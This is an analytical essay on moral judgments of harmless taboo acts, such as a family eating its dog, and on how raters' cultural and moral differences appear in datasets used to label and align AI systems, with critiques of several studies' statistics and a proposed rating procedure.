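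Remembering the long number did not change how wrong or how infuriating the students found the act. In the first of the two experiments, when the story described no harm, students who did not have to remember the long number thought the taboo act violated people's rights more than the ordinary one did, while students who had to remember it showed no clear difference. Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla concluded that people condemn the act first and work out the rights violation later, if they have attention to spare.

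The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it sounds. An effect that is clear in one group and unclear in another may still be about the same size in both, and a direct comparison of the groups in that experiment found no significant difference (p = .78). The second memory experiment, with 95 students after exclusions, did find a significant difference, but the paper reports the effect in one group and then attributes it to the other in the conclusion that follows. This may be a simple slip, but the argument depends on this result more than any other.

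The memory task result is also in tension with the theory of dyadic morality, because if people see victims automatically, a memory task should not prevent it. Both accounts could be partly true, since a quick impression that somebody suffers is different from a considered opinion that somebody's rights were violated. The memory task affected only opinions about rights, so it cannot show that people invent worries about disease or family quarrels.

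In the last experiment, students rated the taboo act as more wrong than the ordinary one, at 6.1 against 5.3 on a nine-point scale, but they did not think it caused more actual harm to others. This is hard to explain if people condemn only harm. They did think the taboo act violated rights slightly more, but their average rating for that was only 3.5 out of 9. The result is evidence that something besides harm contributes to judgments of wrongness, but the difference in wrongness was less than a point, so it does not show that this other factor contributes most.

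### How much does disgust explain?

Haidt originally attributed such condemnation mainly to disgust. In an earlier study, Royzman and two colleagues had found that people who are easily disgusted were no more likely than others to condemn Julie and Mark, but people who expected harm were. Their 2015 surveys gave a similar result. Students who felt more disgusted by the story condemned it more, but disgust was no longer a significant predictor once the researchers controlled for whether students believed the siblings' relationship would survive.

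In five of the six vignettes that Stanley and colleagues studied, however, disgust was more closely related to wrongness than perceived risk was. One can calculate from their published correlations how much of each relationship remains when the other factor is held constant. In the cousins vignette, the correlation between risk and wrongness falls from .61 to about .18, while the correlation between disgust and wrongness falls only from .80 to about .67. In the Jennifer vignette, the correlation for risk falls from .57 to about .31, and the correlation for disgust falls from .71 to about .58.

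Stanley and colleagues asked people how disgusted they were, whereas Royzman and colleagues asked about gagging, nausea and loss of appetite, which seem to matter less to moral judgment. People often use "disgusted" to mean something close to angry, as Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla point out, so a high disgust rating may just mean that the person thought the act was wrong.

Experiments that induce disgust avoid this problem. Researchers disgust participants with something irrelevant, such as a bad smell, and test whether the participants judge other people's actions more harshly. Some early studies found that they did. Landy and Goodwin pooled the available experiments in a 2015 meta-analysis, *Does incidental disgust amplify moral judgment?*, and found a small overall effect.

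This small effect is a problem for the view that condemnation is mostly revulsion. If disgust were enough to produce a moral verdict, its source should not matter much. But the small effect does not prove that condemners are thinking about harm. Disgust at the act itself could still influence their judgment even if disgust at a smell in the room has little effect. People can also condemn an act without feeling disgust, because they can calmly believe that one does not eat a member of the household.

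In Haidt's later moral foundations theory, purity is a concern about bodily and spiritual contamination and degradation. His questionnaire measures it partly by asking whether people should avoid disgusting acts "even if no one is harmed". Someone who agrees has a principle as well as a feeling of disgust. Royzman and colleagues observe that Haidt's interviewers had told students that being disgusting does not make an act wrong, which ruled out the reason such a person would give. This does not settle how much moral weight disgust deserves.

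### Why the direction matters

If a belief in harm causes the condemnation, better information could change a rater's label. If the condemnation causes the belief, the information may remove the belief and leave the label as it was. A simple two-part model makes the difference visible:

condemnation = (chance of harm × weight on harm) + weight on purity

The chance of harm is the rater's own estimate, from 0 to 1. The weight on harm is how strongly the rater would condemn the act if harm were certain. The weight on purity is how strongly the rater condemns the act regardless of harm. It can also represent any other norm, such as loyalty to a pet or respect for a flag. Suppose two raters, Marta and Jonas, read about the family that ate its dog, and each calls an act wrong if the score is 4 or more. The numbers are invented.

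| Rater | Chance of harm | Weight on harm | Weight on purity | Score at first | Score if the chance of harm is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 0.6 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Jonas | 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Both reach a score of 6, and both might prefer a reply that condemns the family to one that permits the meal, which would make their preference labels identical. Suppose someone they trust then tells them that a vet had declared the meat safe before dinner, that nobody got sick, and that the children were not upset. Marta would say she had been worried about disease and about the children, and has no objection left. Jonas would say he never really expected anyone to get sick, and that a family still should not eat its dog.

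Asking each of them beforehand how likely harm was would have revealed the difference, but only if raters form their beliefs about harm before they condemn the act. Suppose a third rater, Lin, condemns the meal entirely on grounds of purity, with a weight of 6, then looks for a justification and decides that the chance of harm must have been 0.6. In a survey, Lin would give the same answers as Marta to both questions. The assurance would also reduce Lin's estimate of harm to 0, but Lin's condemnation would stay at 6 because the estimate never contributed to it.

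Assuring people that an act is harmless is an imperfect test, because they may not believe it. If Marta only lowers her estimate from 0.6 to 0.5, her score falls to 5 and she looks just like Jonas. This is roughly what happened with the students who heard that Julie and Mark would come to no harm. They kept their verdict, and Haidt's method would have classed them as people whose minds facts could not change, although they had not accepted the facts. Repeating the test on raters therefore requires checking whether they believed the assurance as well as whether they changed their minds.

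Raters who sincerely try to believe that an act is harmless may still fail. In a 1980 experiment that Royzman and colleagues describe, Anderson, Lepper and Ross gave people case histories suggesting that risk-taking made firefighters better, or worse, at their jobs. They then told everyone that this evidence was worthless, but people still judged almost as if it were sound. Marta might likewise keep worrying about the meat after agreeing that there is nothing to worry about. Her disagreement with a more permissive rater would then come from a belief about harm, but would still be hard to resolve with information.

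Real raters are probably mixtures of Marta, Jonas and Lin, in proportions that depend on the act. The studies of Julie and Mark found many people like Marta, as one would expect from a story about siblings. We have more reason to expect people like Jonas in the cases of the dog and the flag. In the 1993 interviews, the class gap remained among adults who named no victim, although some of them may have been thinking of a risk that they did not count as hurting anyone. A developer who explained to every rater that the dog meat was safe should still expect some to prefer the reply that condemns the family.

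## Does moral and cultural difference show in the ratings used for AI systems?

No public preference dataset appears to be built around harmless taboo acts. As far as published work shows, nobody has asked raters in several countries to choose between a reply that condemns the family for eating its dog and a reply that permits it. The large studies of how raters differ have used online comments, chatbot conversations and AI-generated images, and they mostly asked whether something was offensive or unsafe. We can only infer from their results how raters would differ over taboo acts, because an offensive comment usually insults somebody, while the dog story has no victim.

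### The closest data

Some datasets do record moral judgments about acts. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) contains 292,000 rules of everyday conduct, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Online workers read one-sentence situations taken from an advice column, a set of short stories and two Reddit forums where people confess things or ask whether they were in the wrong. They wrote down the rules each situation brought to mind and marked whether a rule was about morality, a social norm or ordinary advice, which is close to the distinction Turiel and Shweder argued about.

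The dataset is less useful for studying disagreement. Most rules have only one set of labels, which includes a worker's guess about how many people would agree with the rule. A worker who grew up where everyone shares a taboo may guess that nearly everyone agrees. Four hundred of the rules have labels from 50 workers each, and *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) adds those workers' gender, age and income. But Forbes and colleagues limited the project to English-speaking cultures in North America, so even these labels cannot show how countries differ.

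Psychologists' test stories come closer to taboo acts. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) describes 132 vignettes, each about behavior that violates one moral foundation. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses vignettes of this kind, including one in which a morgue employee eats his pizza off a dead body. Respondents rated another purity vignette, about a drunk man who offers sex to everyone in a bar, at 3.4, nearly as high as the 3.6 for a boy who sets traps to kill stray cats. These ratings do not show how much people disagreed. The vignettes also begin with "You see", so there is always an onlooker, whereas Haidt and colleagues kept the acts in their stories private to rule out harm to onlookers.

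The most direct result comes from testing an AI system rather than its raters. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, judged short descriptions of situations as good, bad or discretionary. Its training data held 1.7 million moral judgments from five datasets, including *Social Chemistry 101* and Scruples. Little is known about the Scruples raters except that they worked on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks whose American workers tend to be younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans overall. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave Delphi questionnaires about morality. Its answers gave most weight to autonomy, then divinity, then community, much as one would expect from young Americans.

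Yet Delphi judged all five of Haidt's harmless stories wrong. The Philadelphia students in the 1993 study, who probably resemble Delphi's raters more than the other groups do, had called such acts even a little wrong only 40 percent of the time. Fraser and colleagues had expected some inconsistency, because training averages over people who hold different principles. Delphi may also have learned to react to words about dead pets and sex. Either way, Delphi's general moral profile poorly predicted its verdicts on these acts, and the same could be true of a rater's profile.

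### Moral values and offensive comments

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) measured raters' moral values and collected their ratings. They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 social media comments on a five-point scale from not offensive at all to extremely offensive. The researchers picked half of the 4,554 comments because they were likely to cause disagreement, and another 40 percent because they mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion. They published the ratings as the D3CODE dataset.

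On a scale starting at 0, the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, but 0.80 in Oceania and in a group of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. The gaps between regions remained after the researchers accounted for age, gender or socioeconomic status. Regions differed somewhat less among the half of raters who had read a definition of extremely offensive language, but they still differed, so clearer instructions would remove only part of such disagreement.

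After rating the comments, everyone answered a 36-statement questionnaire about six moral foundations: Purity, Care (concern about emotional and physical harm to other people), Equality, Proportionality, Loyalty and Authority.

Davani and colleagues then tested whether differences in these values explain the regional differences. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables a third explains. For example, if people in one region care more about purity, and people who care more about purity find more comments offensive, then concern for purity may partly explain that region's higher ratings. If it does, the gap should be smaller between people from different regions who have the same Purity score.

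The researchers had already found that region predicted ratings, and they next found that it predicted all six moral scores. They then added one score at a time to the statistical model of the ratings and estimated how much of the effect of region passed through that score. Only Care and Purity had significant average mediated effects, of −0.034 and −0.007. (The sign depends on which region serves as the comparison.) Both are small beside the 0.39-point gap between the highest and lowest regional averages.

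Mediation analysis cannot establish that moral values cause the ratings. Participants answered the questionnaire after rating 40 comments, many of them unpleasant, which might have affected their answers. Some people also favor the high end of any scale, which would make them look both more moral and more easily offended. But if that habit fully explained the results, the association between moral values and ratings should have appeared for all six moral foundations, not just two.

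The Purity result is the most relevant to harmless taboos because it suggests that concerns beyond harm influence ratings even of ordinary online abuse. But the questionnaire measures how much people care about harm and purity in general, not how much harm they saw in a particular comment. In the earlier example, it could distinguish Jonas, who cares about purity, from Marta, who does not. If two people had identical scores but only one believed that a comment would hurt somebody, the questionnaire could not explain their disagreement.

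### Most of the variation lies between individuals

Individual differences accounted for 39.5 percent of the variance, or spread, in the ratings. Differences between countries accounted for 2.9 percent and those between regions for 0.7 percent. The rest came from the comments themselves and from variation the model did not explain. Judging by the spreads that Davani and colleagues report, two people typically differ in overall strictness about three times as much as two countries do.

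The 39.5 percent figure includes every stable difference between raters, not only their moral values. Raters may also differ in how much they avoid the ends of the scale, in their sensitivity to offense, or in a mood that lasted through the task, which usually took 13 minutes. Measured moral values had a much smaller effect. People who scored one point above their country's average on Care, on a scale from 1 to 5, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For Purity, the difference was 0.05 points, so moving from the lowest possible score to the highest would raise a rating by only 0.2 points.

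Even if Care scores had a standard deviation of one point, which would be large for that scale, they would explain less than 3 percent of the variation between individuals. The study's claim that moral values matter far more than geography is therefore too strong. The study found that individuals differ far more than countries do, for reasons that are mostly unknown.

The comparison between personal and national values also has a weakness. Davani and colleagues split each person's Care score into the average for the person's country and the person's distance from that average. They concluded that personal values matter more, because distance from the average predicted ratings while the national average did not reach statistical significance. But the estimated effect of the national average was larger, at 0.27 points compared with 0.14 for distance from it. The national estimate was less certain,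 as expected with thousands of people but only 21 countries. For Purity, both estimates were 0.05.

The researchers also compared raters' judgments with those of Perspective API, a commercial system that scores comments for toxicity. It agreed slightly more with raters who scored high on Care, but its agreement had no clear relationship to their Purity scores. A reward model trained on similar data might represent a rater like Jonas less well than one like Marta, though nobody tested this on preference labels.

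### Eight datasets compared

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for cultural differences in a wider range of ratings. They searched 1,062 candidate publications and found only eight datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and where the raters came from. One of the eight was D3CODE, so their study does not independently confirm the result of Davani and colleagues.

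Three of the others contain safety ratings of AI output. For DICES, 119 people in the United States and India rated chatbot conversations, with about 52 ratings per conversation. For DIVE, 636 people born in about 50 countries rated AI-generated images. PRISM is the closest of the eight to preference data. Its roughly 1,300 raters, born in 69 countries, each rated only their own conversations with chatbots, so a low safety score might come from a strict rater or from one who had raised a risky topic.

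None of these datasets recorded which culture the raters felt they belonged to. Saakyan and colleagues instead used the country where each rater was born or had lived to assign them to a cultural zone, a group of countries with similar average answers in the World Values Survey. The survey's map of cultures has two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation.

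They then fitted a multilevel model, which separates the influence of the rater from that of the thing rated:

rating = baseline + demographics + cultural zone + rater + item + error

The rater term is one person's tendency to rate everything higher or lower than others do. The item term is how severe everyone tends to find a particular comment, conversation or image. Demographics are age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. For datasets with yes-or-no answers, the researchers used a version of the model that predicts the chance of a yes. They fitted the model with and without the cultural zone and compared how well each matched the data. They also measured how much adding the zone reduced the rater term's variance, because any reduction is variation between people that culture can account for.

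| Dataset | What people rated | Did zone add to demographics? | Fall in rater variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI images | Yes | 18.5% |
| DICES | Chatbot conversations | Yes | 6.5% |
| D3CODE | Offensive comments | Yes | 4.8% |
| Severity | Types of harmful content | Yes | 3.2% |
| CREHate | Hateful comments | Yes | 1.1% |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | Yes | 1.1% |
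| NLPositionality | Hateful comments | No | 2.1% |
| DIVE | AI-generated images | No | None |

Cultural zone improved prediction in six of the eight datasets, and rater variance fell by an average of 4.6 percent across all eight. Without CulturalFrames, the average would be about 2.7 percent. In CulturalFrames, people from each culture rated a separate set of images, so some of the apparent cultural difference between raters could come from the images. Cultural zone did not improve prediction in NLPositionality, but this is weak evidence against an effect of culture because 97 percent of that dataset's raters came from a single zone.

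A more basic reason for caution in extending the result to taboo acts is that the model gives each zone one number, which makes its raters stricter or more lenient about everything. If people in one zone condemned eating the dog but did not mind the flag, and people in another felt the reverse, the two zones could have the same average strictness. The model would then show no cultural difference between them.

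### Items that only one group would call unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues sorted raters into the four quarters of the cultural map to find items on which cultures disagree. They call an item culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one quarter would probably consider it unsafe. A company that recruited nobody from that quarter would label the item safe. One example was a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church as slow to "wise up". All five raters from the traditional, self-expression quarter considered it offensive, and none of the eight from the secular, self-expression quarter did.

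Few items have enough ratings to establish a whole quarter's view, so the researchers estimated probabilities. They required at least three raters from a quarter, who could not all be of the same gender or age group. In two of the six datasets they analyzed this way, the raters also could not all be of the same ethnicity. On graded scales, the researchers usually counted any answer above the lowest as unsafe. They then estimated the chance that a majority of the quarter would call the item unsafe, assuming beforehand that every possible rate of unsafe answers was equally likely. To score an item, they multiplied the chance that one quarter's majority would call it unsafe by the chance, for each of the other quarters, that its majority would not.

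For example, three people in each of two quarters might rate a comment, with two in the first quarter and none in the second calling it unsafe. The chance that most of the first quarter would call it unsafe is about 0.69, and the chance that most of the second would not is about 0.94. The score is 0.69 × 0.94, or about 0.64. In the main analysis, any item scoring above 0.5 is culturally sensitive, so this comment qualifies, but it would not with a cutoff of 0.7. If all three people in the first quarter had called it unsafe, it would score about 0.88 and exceed both cutoffs.

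The published rate of culturally sensitive items depends heavily on the cutoff. About 10 percent of items counted as culturally sensitive at a cutoff of 0.5, about 3 percent at 0.7, and 0.4 percent at 0.9. Saakyan and colleagues chose the lower cutoff because they considered it worse to miss unsafe content than to flag too much.

Some of the 10 percent probably reflects chance. If two quarters held the same views on a comment, with half the people in each thinking it unsafe, random samples of three from each would still produce a score above 0.5 about 22 percent of the time, and above 0.7 only 3 percent of the time. These figures don't estimate the error in the study, because most items had more raters and many were far from evenly divided. But half the comments in D3CODE were chosen because people were likely to disagree about them, which makes close votes common.

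General strictness can also produce culturally sensitive items. In D3CODE, 289 of the 485 such items were ones that only the traditional, survival quarter would call unsafe. If raters there gave higher ratings in general, theirs could be the only quarter to call many borderline comments unsafe, even if they held no norm that the others lacked. The measure also misses some real divisions. It ignores items that two quarters would call unsafe and two would not, and items that three would call unsafe and one would not. A taboo that most of the world shares would fall into this last group. So the 10 percent does not measure the share of moral questions on which cultures disagree.

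### How can culture explain so little and still change the verdict?

The results of the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Davani and colleagues found that country and region accounted for about 8 percent of the consistent variation between raters. In the same data, Saakyan and colleagues found that cultural zones alone accounted for about 5 percent. In both analyses, culture has a real influence, but it is much smaller than the differences among people from the same place, and it is easy to detect only because there were 4,309 raters.

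A small influence can still reverse a majority vote. Suppose 55 percent of raters in one country call a comment unsafe and 45 percent in another country do. A rater's country would explain only 1 percent of the variation in the answers, yet the majorities in the two countries would disagree. The same 10-point difference would not change the majority vote on a comment that about 90 percent of all raters called unsafe. A developer who recruits from one country will therefore get most labels right for other countries, and the errors will mainly be on comments that divide raters almost evenly.

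Harmless taboo acts may divide groups more sharply than the 2.9 percent for countries in D3CODE suggests. When lower-class adults in Recife and students in Philadelphia judged the dog story in 1993, group membership explained roughly a third of the variation in their 60 answers. That share cannot be compared directly with the D3CODE figure, because it is the widest contrast for that story among six groups of adults and reflects class as well as country. It still makes 2.9 percent a poor prediction for taboo acts.

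The rater pools may understate the gap for another reason. Davani and colleagues recruited everyone through one platform and accepted only people who reported a high level of English. They rightly defend this as a realistic picture of how companies collect labels for English text. But a Brazilian who reads English well and does paid tasks online probably has more in common with the students Haidt and colleagues interviewed than with the adults at the night school in Recife.

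### Newer measurements of raters' values

If country predicts little about an individual rater, a developer might do better to measure raters' values directly. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the same 150 requests to an AI system, from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). An AI system wrote the requests in graded versions, and the researchers selected mostly borderline ones. The raters also completed questionnaires on moral foundations, life values, empathy and other traits.

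The raters' measured traits together explained 2.3 percent of the variance in ratings. Including combinations of traits, such as education with a caring outlook, raised this to 6.9 percent. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved danger to a child, explained 27 percent. Li and colleagues point out that traits could never have explained much, because most of the variation lay between requests. Their point is fair, since the requests ranged from innocent to criminal.

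The 6.9 percent may still be too high. The final model contained 24 traits and combinations of traits but was fitted to only 100 people. It also had no separate term for each person's general strictness, so it counted one strict rater's 150 answers as 150 pieces of evidence about that rater's traits. It would be worth testing whether the model predicts new people's answers before relying on the result.

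Raters who leaned toward authority and power, and away from concern for everyone's welfare, gave slightly higher harm ratings to requests involving sexual content. How important religion was to a rater did not predict ratings by itself. More educated raters gave lower harm ratings, which resembles the pattern among the permissive students in the 1993 study. But these raters were judging requests to an AI system, and someone could think a sexual act is wrong without seeing harm in a question about it.

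Other recent projects have collected information about moral values on a smaller scale. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a multilingual hate speech dataset, includes its raters' scores on the same moral foundations questionnaire that Davani and colleagues used. It had two raters for Portuguese and one each for Persian, Italian and English, so a difference between languages could come from the culture or from the individual raters. *Just a strange pic* (2025) used a language model to identify the moral foundations that people mention in comments they write while judging the safety of images. Such comments could show whether a rater objects to harm or to degradation in a particular case, which a general questionnaire cannot. But people who object to something because it is disgusting may write that it is dangerous, much as the students who read about Julie and Mark looked for reasons their interviewer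 would accept.

### Can language models stand in for the missing raters?

Recruiting raters from every part of the cultural map is expensive, so developers might use a language model to predict their ratings instead. Saakyan and colleagues tested this approach with four models. They trained DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B on actual ratings. They gave Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano a description of the values in each quarter of the map and asked them how a rater from there would judge each item.

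The researchers scored the models with F1, a measure that rewards finding unsafe items and penalizes false alarms. Their baseline was a rule that labels everything unsafe. The models beat this baseline on DICES and on CREHate, a collection of hateful comments, but not reliably on D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with ratings from all four quarters. For the quarter with secular and survival values and the quarter with traditional and self-expression values, all four models scored about the same as the baseline or worse.

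These were small or inexpensive models, and the researchers ran the two prompted ones at a low reasoning setting, so a stronger system might do better. But a developer would have to check it against real raters from each quarter, which brings back most of the cost. The correct answers were also estimates from a handful of people, which limited how well any model could do.

The trained models were somewhat better at predicting where people would disagree. They were tested on equal numbers of comments that every quarter considered safe and comments that only one of the quarters considered unsafe. Gemma reached an F1 of 0.72, compared with about 0.67 for labeling every comment sensitive. DeBERTa did about as well, but its advantage over that baseline was not statistically significant. Models trained for this task on D3CODE did not transfer to DICES or CREHate. Saakyan and colleagues recommend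 using such a model only to decide which items to send to a more varied group of people. Even that would be risky for the dog story, since nobody has trained such a model on harmless taboo acts.

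## How can a lasting moral difference be told from noise or misunderstanding?

A preference label does not show why the rater chose it. Suppose one rater prefers reply C, which condemns the family for eating its dog, and another prefers reply P, which says they did nothing wrong. The first rater may have believed for years that people should not eat their pets, or she may have formed that opinion on the spot because the task required an answer. She may also have misread the task and marked the reply she thought was worse, or clicked on the wrong one by accident.

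Researchers long assumed that each item had one right answer and that raters who missed it were making mistakes, though some did model the disagreement itself. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential 1979 method by Dawid and Skene that estimates the true labels and each rater's reliability together. That makes sense if the question is whether a photo shows a bird, but on moral questions the method could treat a rater with firm but unusual views as careless.

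This attitude changed as researchers took up subjects like hate speech and replaced experts with crowds of online workers. According to Xu, Santosh and Plank in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, more researchers came to see disagreement as information that could improve a model. In 2022 Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for legitimate disagreement, as opposed to errors such as misclicks. Xu and colleagues now want developers to preserve this variation for its own sake, because it reflects the diversity of human values. They concede that it is still hard to separate from error in practice.

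### Labels with no opinion behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels don't reflect any preference the rater held before being asked. They draw on a 1964 study by Converse, who found that people often gave essentially random answers when he asked them the same political question months apart. Such answers are called non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, and from measurement artifacts, which result from confusion or carelessness. They would exclude non-attitudes from training but interpret constructed preferences with caution, since these carry some information about what a rater values.

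To find examples, the researchers searched PRISM for people who had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. In 44 cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One of the 14 involved a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, which the same person scored 87 one time and 54 another. The rater may have seen it as balanced once and evasive the other time.

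These numbers don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers classified only answers that had changed. The classification also depended on their opinion of the content. They reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so unstable ratings of greetings counted as non-attitudes. An unstable answer about the dog would probably count as a constructed preference, because the story gives people something to weigh.

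### What did removing inconsistent raters change?

According to the same paper's abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of the requests in PluriHarms. The appendix gives a lower figure.

Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues could not check whether people repeated their answers. Instead, they sorted the requests into themes, such as harm to children, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation they would expect in random groups of that person's scores. A ratio of 1 means the scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. Most raters had ratios below 1, so they were more consistent than chance, but the researchers split the pool at the median and so treated half the raters as highly inconsistent.

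They then simulated small rater pools by repeatedly drawing five people for each request and taking the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3 percent, compared with drawing from everyone. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 requests, or 7.3 percent. These percentages add up to 18.6, which is probably the source of the headline figure, although they do not explain it. Only the first comparison removes the inconsistent raters, so filtering them out changed about 11 percent of the verdicts.

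The ratio is a questionable measure of inconsistency. Li and colleagues deliberately included requests of different severity, so a careful rater's scores should vary within a theme. Suppose five requests about cruelty to animals range from mild to severe. A strict rater scores them 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, and a lenient one 10, 20, 50, 80 and 100. Both put the requests in the same order. But if random groups of five have an average variance of 1,000 for each rater, the strict rater's ratio is about 0.06 and the lenient rater's is about 1.5, which would make the lenient rater look more erratic than someone who answered at random.

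In the actual data, the less consistent half of raters rated requests 13 points less harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a permissive bias in unstable answers. They could be right, because people who guess will average around 50, which would look lenient if careful raters averaged well above 50. But the filter may also have removed people with a coherent, lenient view.

Ghafouri and colleagues do not check for this, but they do test whether politics, education, age and other traits predict inconsistency, and find almost no relationship. This is some evidence that the filter does not target a demographic group, but people can share a moral view without sharing a demographic profile. A better check would be whether the excluded raters ranked the requests by severity in roughly the same order as everyone else, which people answering at random would not do. Ghafouri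 and colleagues acknowledge that strict filters can discard valid answers, and that nobody has yet shown whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

The problem could be worse for harmless taboo acts. A theme might contain the dog story, the flag story and a story in which someone breaks a taboo and badly hurts another person. A rater who cares only about harm would give two low scores and one high score. A rater who condemns every broken taboo would give three high scores and look more consistent. Filtering by this ratio would then favor raters who condemn harmless acts, even if each rater would repeat their own scores exactly a week later.

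### Asking again after a delay

Repeating the identical question avoids that problem. Chew and colleagues break a label down into parts:

label = true answer + item difficulty + rater's tendency + noise on the occasion

Item difficulty covers errors that an ambiguous item causes in all raters. Rater tendency covers traits that one person brings to every item, such as strictness or expertise, and noise covers lapses from tiredness or distraction. Chew and colleagues also allow the true answer to differ between people when the question is subjective. If a usually lenient rater condemns the dog meal, we cannot tell from a single label whether this is a firm view about pets or a slip. The multilevel models of rater differences have the same limitation when each person rates an item once. If asked again, the rater should repeat a firm view but usually not a slip.

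Even carefully considered moral answers can change from one day to the next. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given facts such as their number of children and time on the waiting list. Each session had 60 choices, and the same six appeared twice in every session. The researchers analyzed 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. On average, they departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard.

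Repeating a question once gives only weak evidence of whether a particular person has a stable view. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20 percent of the time will give different answers 32 percent of the time when asked twice, even though they clearly lean one way. Someone who answers by flipping a coin will give the same answer twice half the time.

A changed answer is not necessarily an error. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer facts in later sessions. These participants may have gotten tired or worked out what mattered to them. The researchers conclude that choices alone don't show which explanation is right, and that studies need to ask people for their reasons.

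In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked raters to explain their labels. Four raters labeled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each reason made sense, including their own, without being told who had written it. They stood by 89 percent of their own. Removing the labels that raters had rejected as their own mistakes raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. So errors caused some of the disagreement, but much of it remained after a second look.

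Reading other people's explanations may also have changed some raters' minds, in which case a rejected label could have been an honest opinion at the time. This matters more for moral questions, so a developer should collect repeated answers before showing raters anyone else's reasons.

Repeated ratings also cannot distinguish a moral conviction from a stable habit. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) shows that the four raters in *VariErr NLI* used the labels at different rates, with one choosing "neutral" most often and another "contradiction". Similarly, a rater who thinks "better" means "more polite" will probably still think so in a month.

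### Raters who would accept either reply

Two raters can have stable but different favorites and still be satisfied with each other's choice. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often a system that keeps only the winning reply discards others that people find acceptable. They had 20 Malaysians judge AI-written replies to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, work and language. Each prompt had three replies, and three people marked each reply as acceptable or not.

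For 85 of the prompts, or 79 percent, a majority of raters accepted at least two of the replies. One prompt was about using Malay in a private company. All three raters accepted a reply with practical advice, and two also accepted one about language and national identity. A rule that kept only the most widely accepted reply would discard the second.

However, the researchers calculated the winning reply from the number of acceptances rather than requiring participants to choose a favorite, and 44 prompts had no unique winner. The study therefore does not show that people who would choose different replies accept each other's choices.

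The 79 percent is also close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 replies they judged, or 65 percent. If each reply had independently had a 65 percent chance of being accepted each time it was judged, about 80 percent of prompts would have had two or more replies with majority support. The 79 percent therefore reflects how readily participants accepted replies in general and is not evidence that they agreed about particular ones.

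The method is still useful for the dog question. In 70 percent of cases, a participant accepted more than one reply to a prompt, which a forced choice would have hidden. The rater who prefers C and the one who prefers P might both accept D, the reply that describes the disagreement. They may be less willing to accept both C and P, which contradict each other. The Malaysian replies sometimes took similar, cautious positions, especially on sensitive prompts, which may have made several of them easier to accept.

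### A procedure for the dog question

A developer could combine these methods. In the first session, raters would choose which of the three replies they prefer and mark each as "acceptable", "not acceptable" or "cannot judge". They would then answer the questions Haidt and colleagues asked about the act itself: whether it was wrong and why, whether it would bother them to see it, whether anyone should interfere, and whether it is also wrong in a country where it is common. The question about harm should ask how likely the meal was to hurt someone, and whom, because a yes-or-no question could miss raters who object to the risk.

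Half of the raters should answer these questions before they see the replies, and the other half afterward. Someone who has just chosen C might condemn the family to seem consistent, and comparing the two halves would show whether raters do this.

The same people would answer everything again one or two weeks later, with the replies in a different order. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items to estimate one person's consistency, so the dog story should be one of several, some of them ordinary cases with a victim. They calculate that repeating 5 percent of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. The extra questions would cost more, but a developer could ask them only about a sample of contested prompts.

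After the second round, raters who expected harm would take the test that distinguished the invented raters Marta and Jonas. They would read an assurance that the meal hurt nobody, then say whether they believed it and whether they still thought the act was wrong.

The developer would also need to keep each person's answers together. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz, 2021) describes four levels of detail for a dataset: one final label, the distribution of labels, each rater's labels under an anonymous identifier, or those labels with information about the rater's background. A distribution could show that 60 percent condemned the dog meal and 60 percent condemned the flag cleaning, but not whether they were the same people. Background information can help explain such patterns, but it is hard to share responsibly.

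Preference datasets are starting to include each rater's scores. HelpSteer2 at first gave only averages and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, left out samples with high disagreement, but its creators later released the individual ratings.

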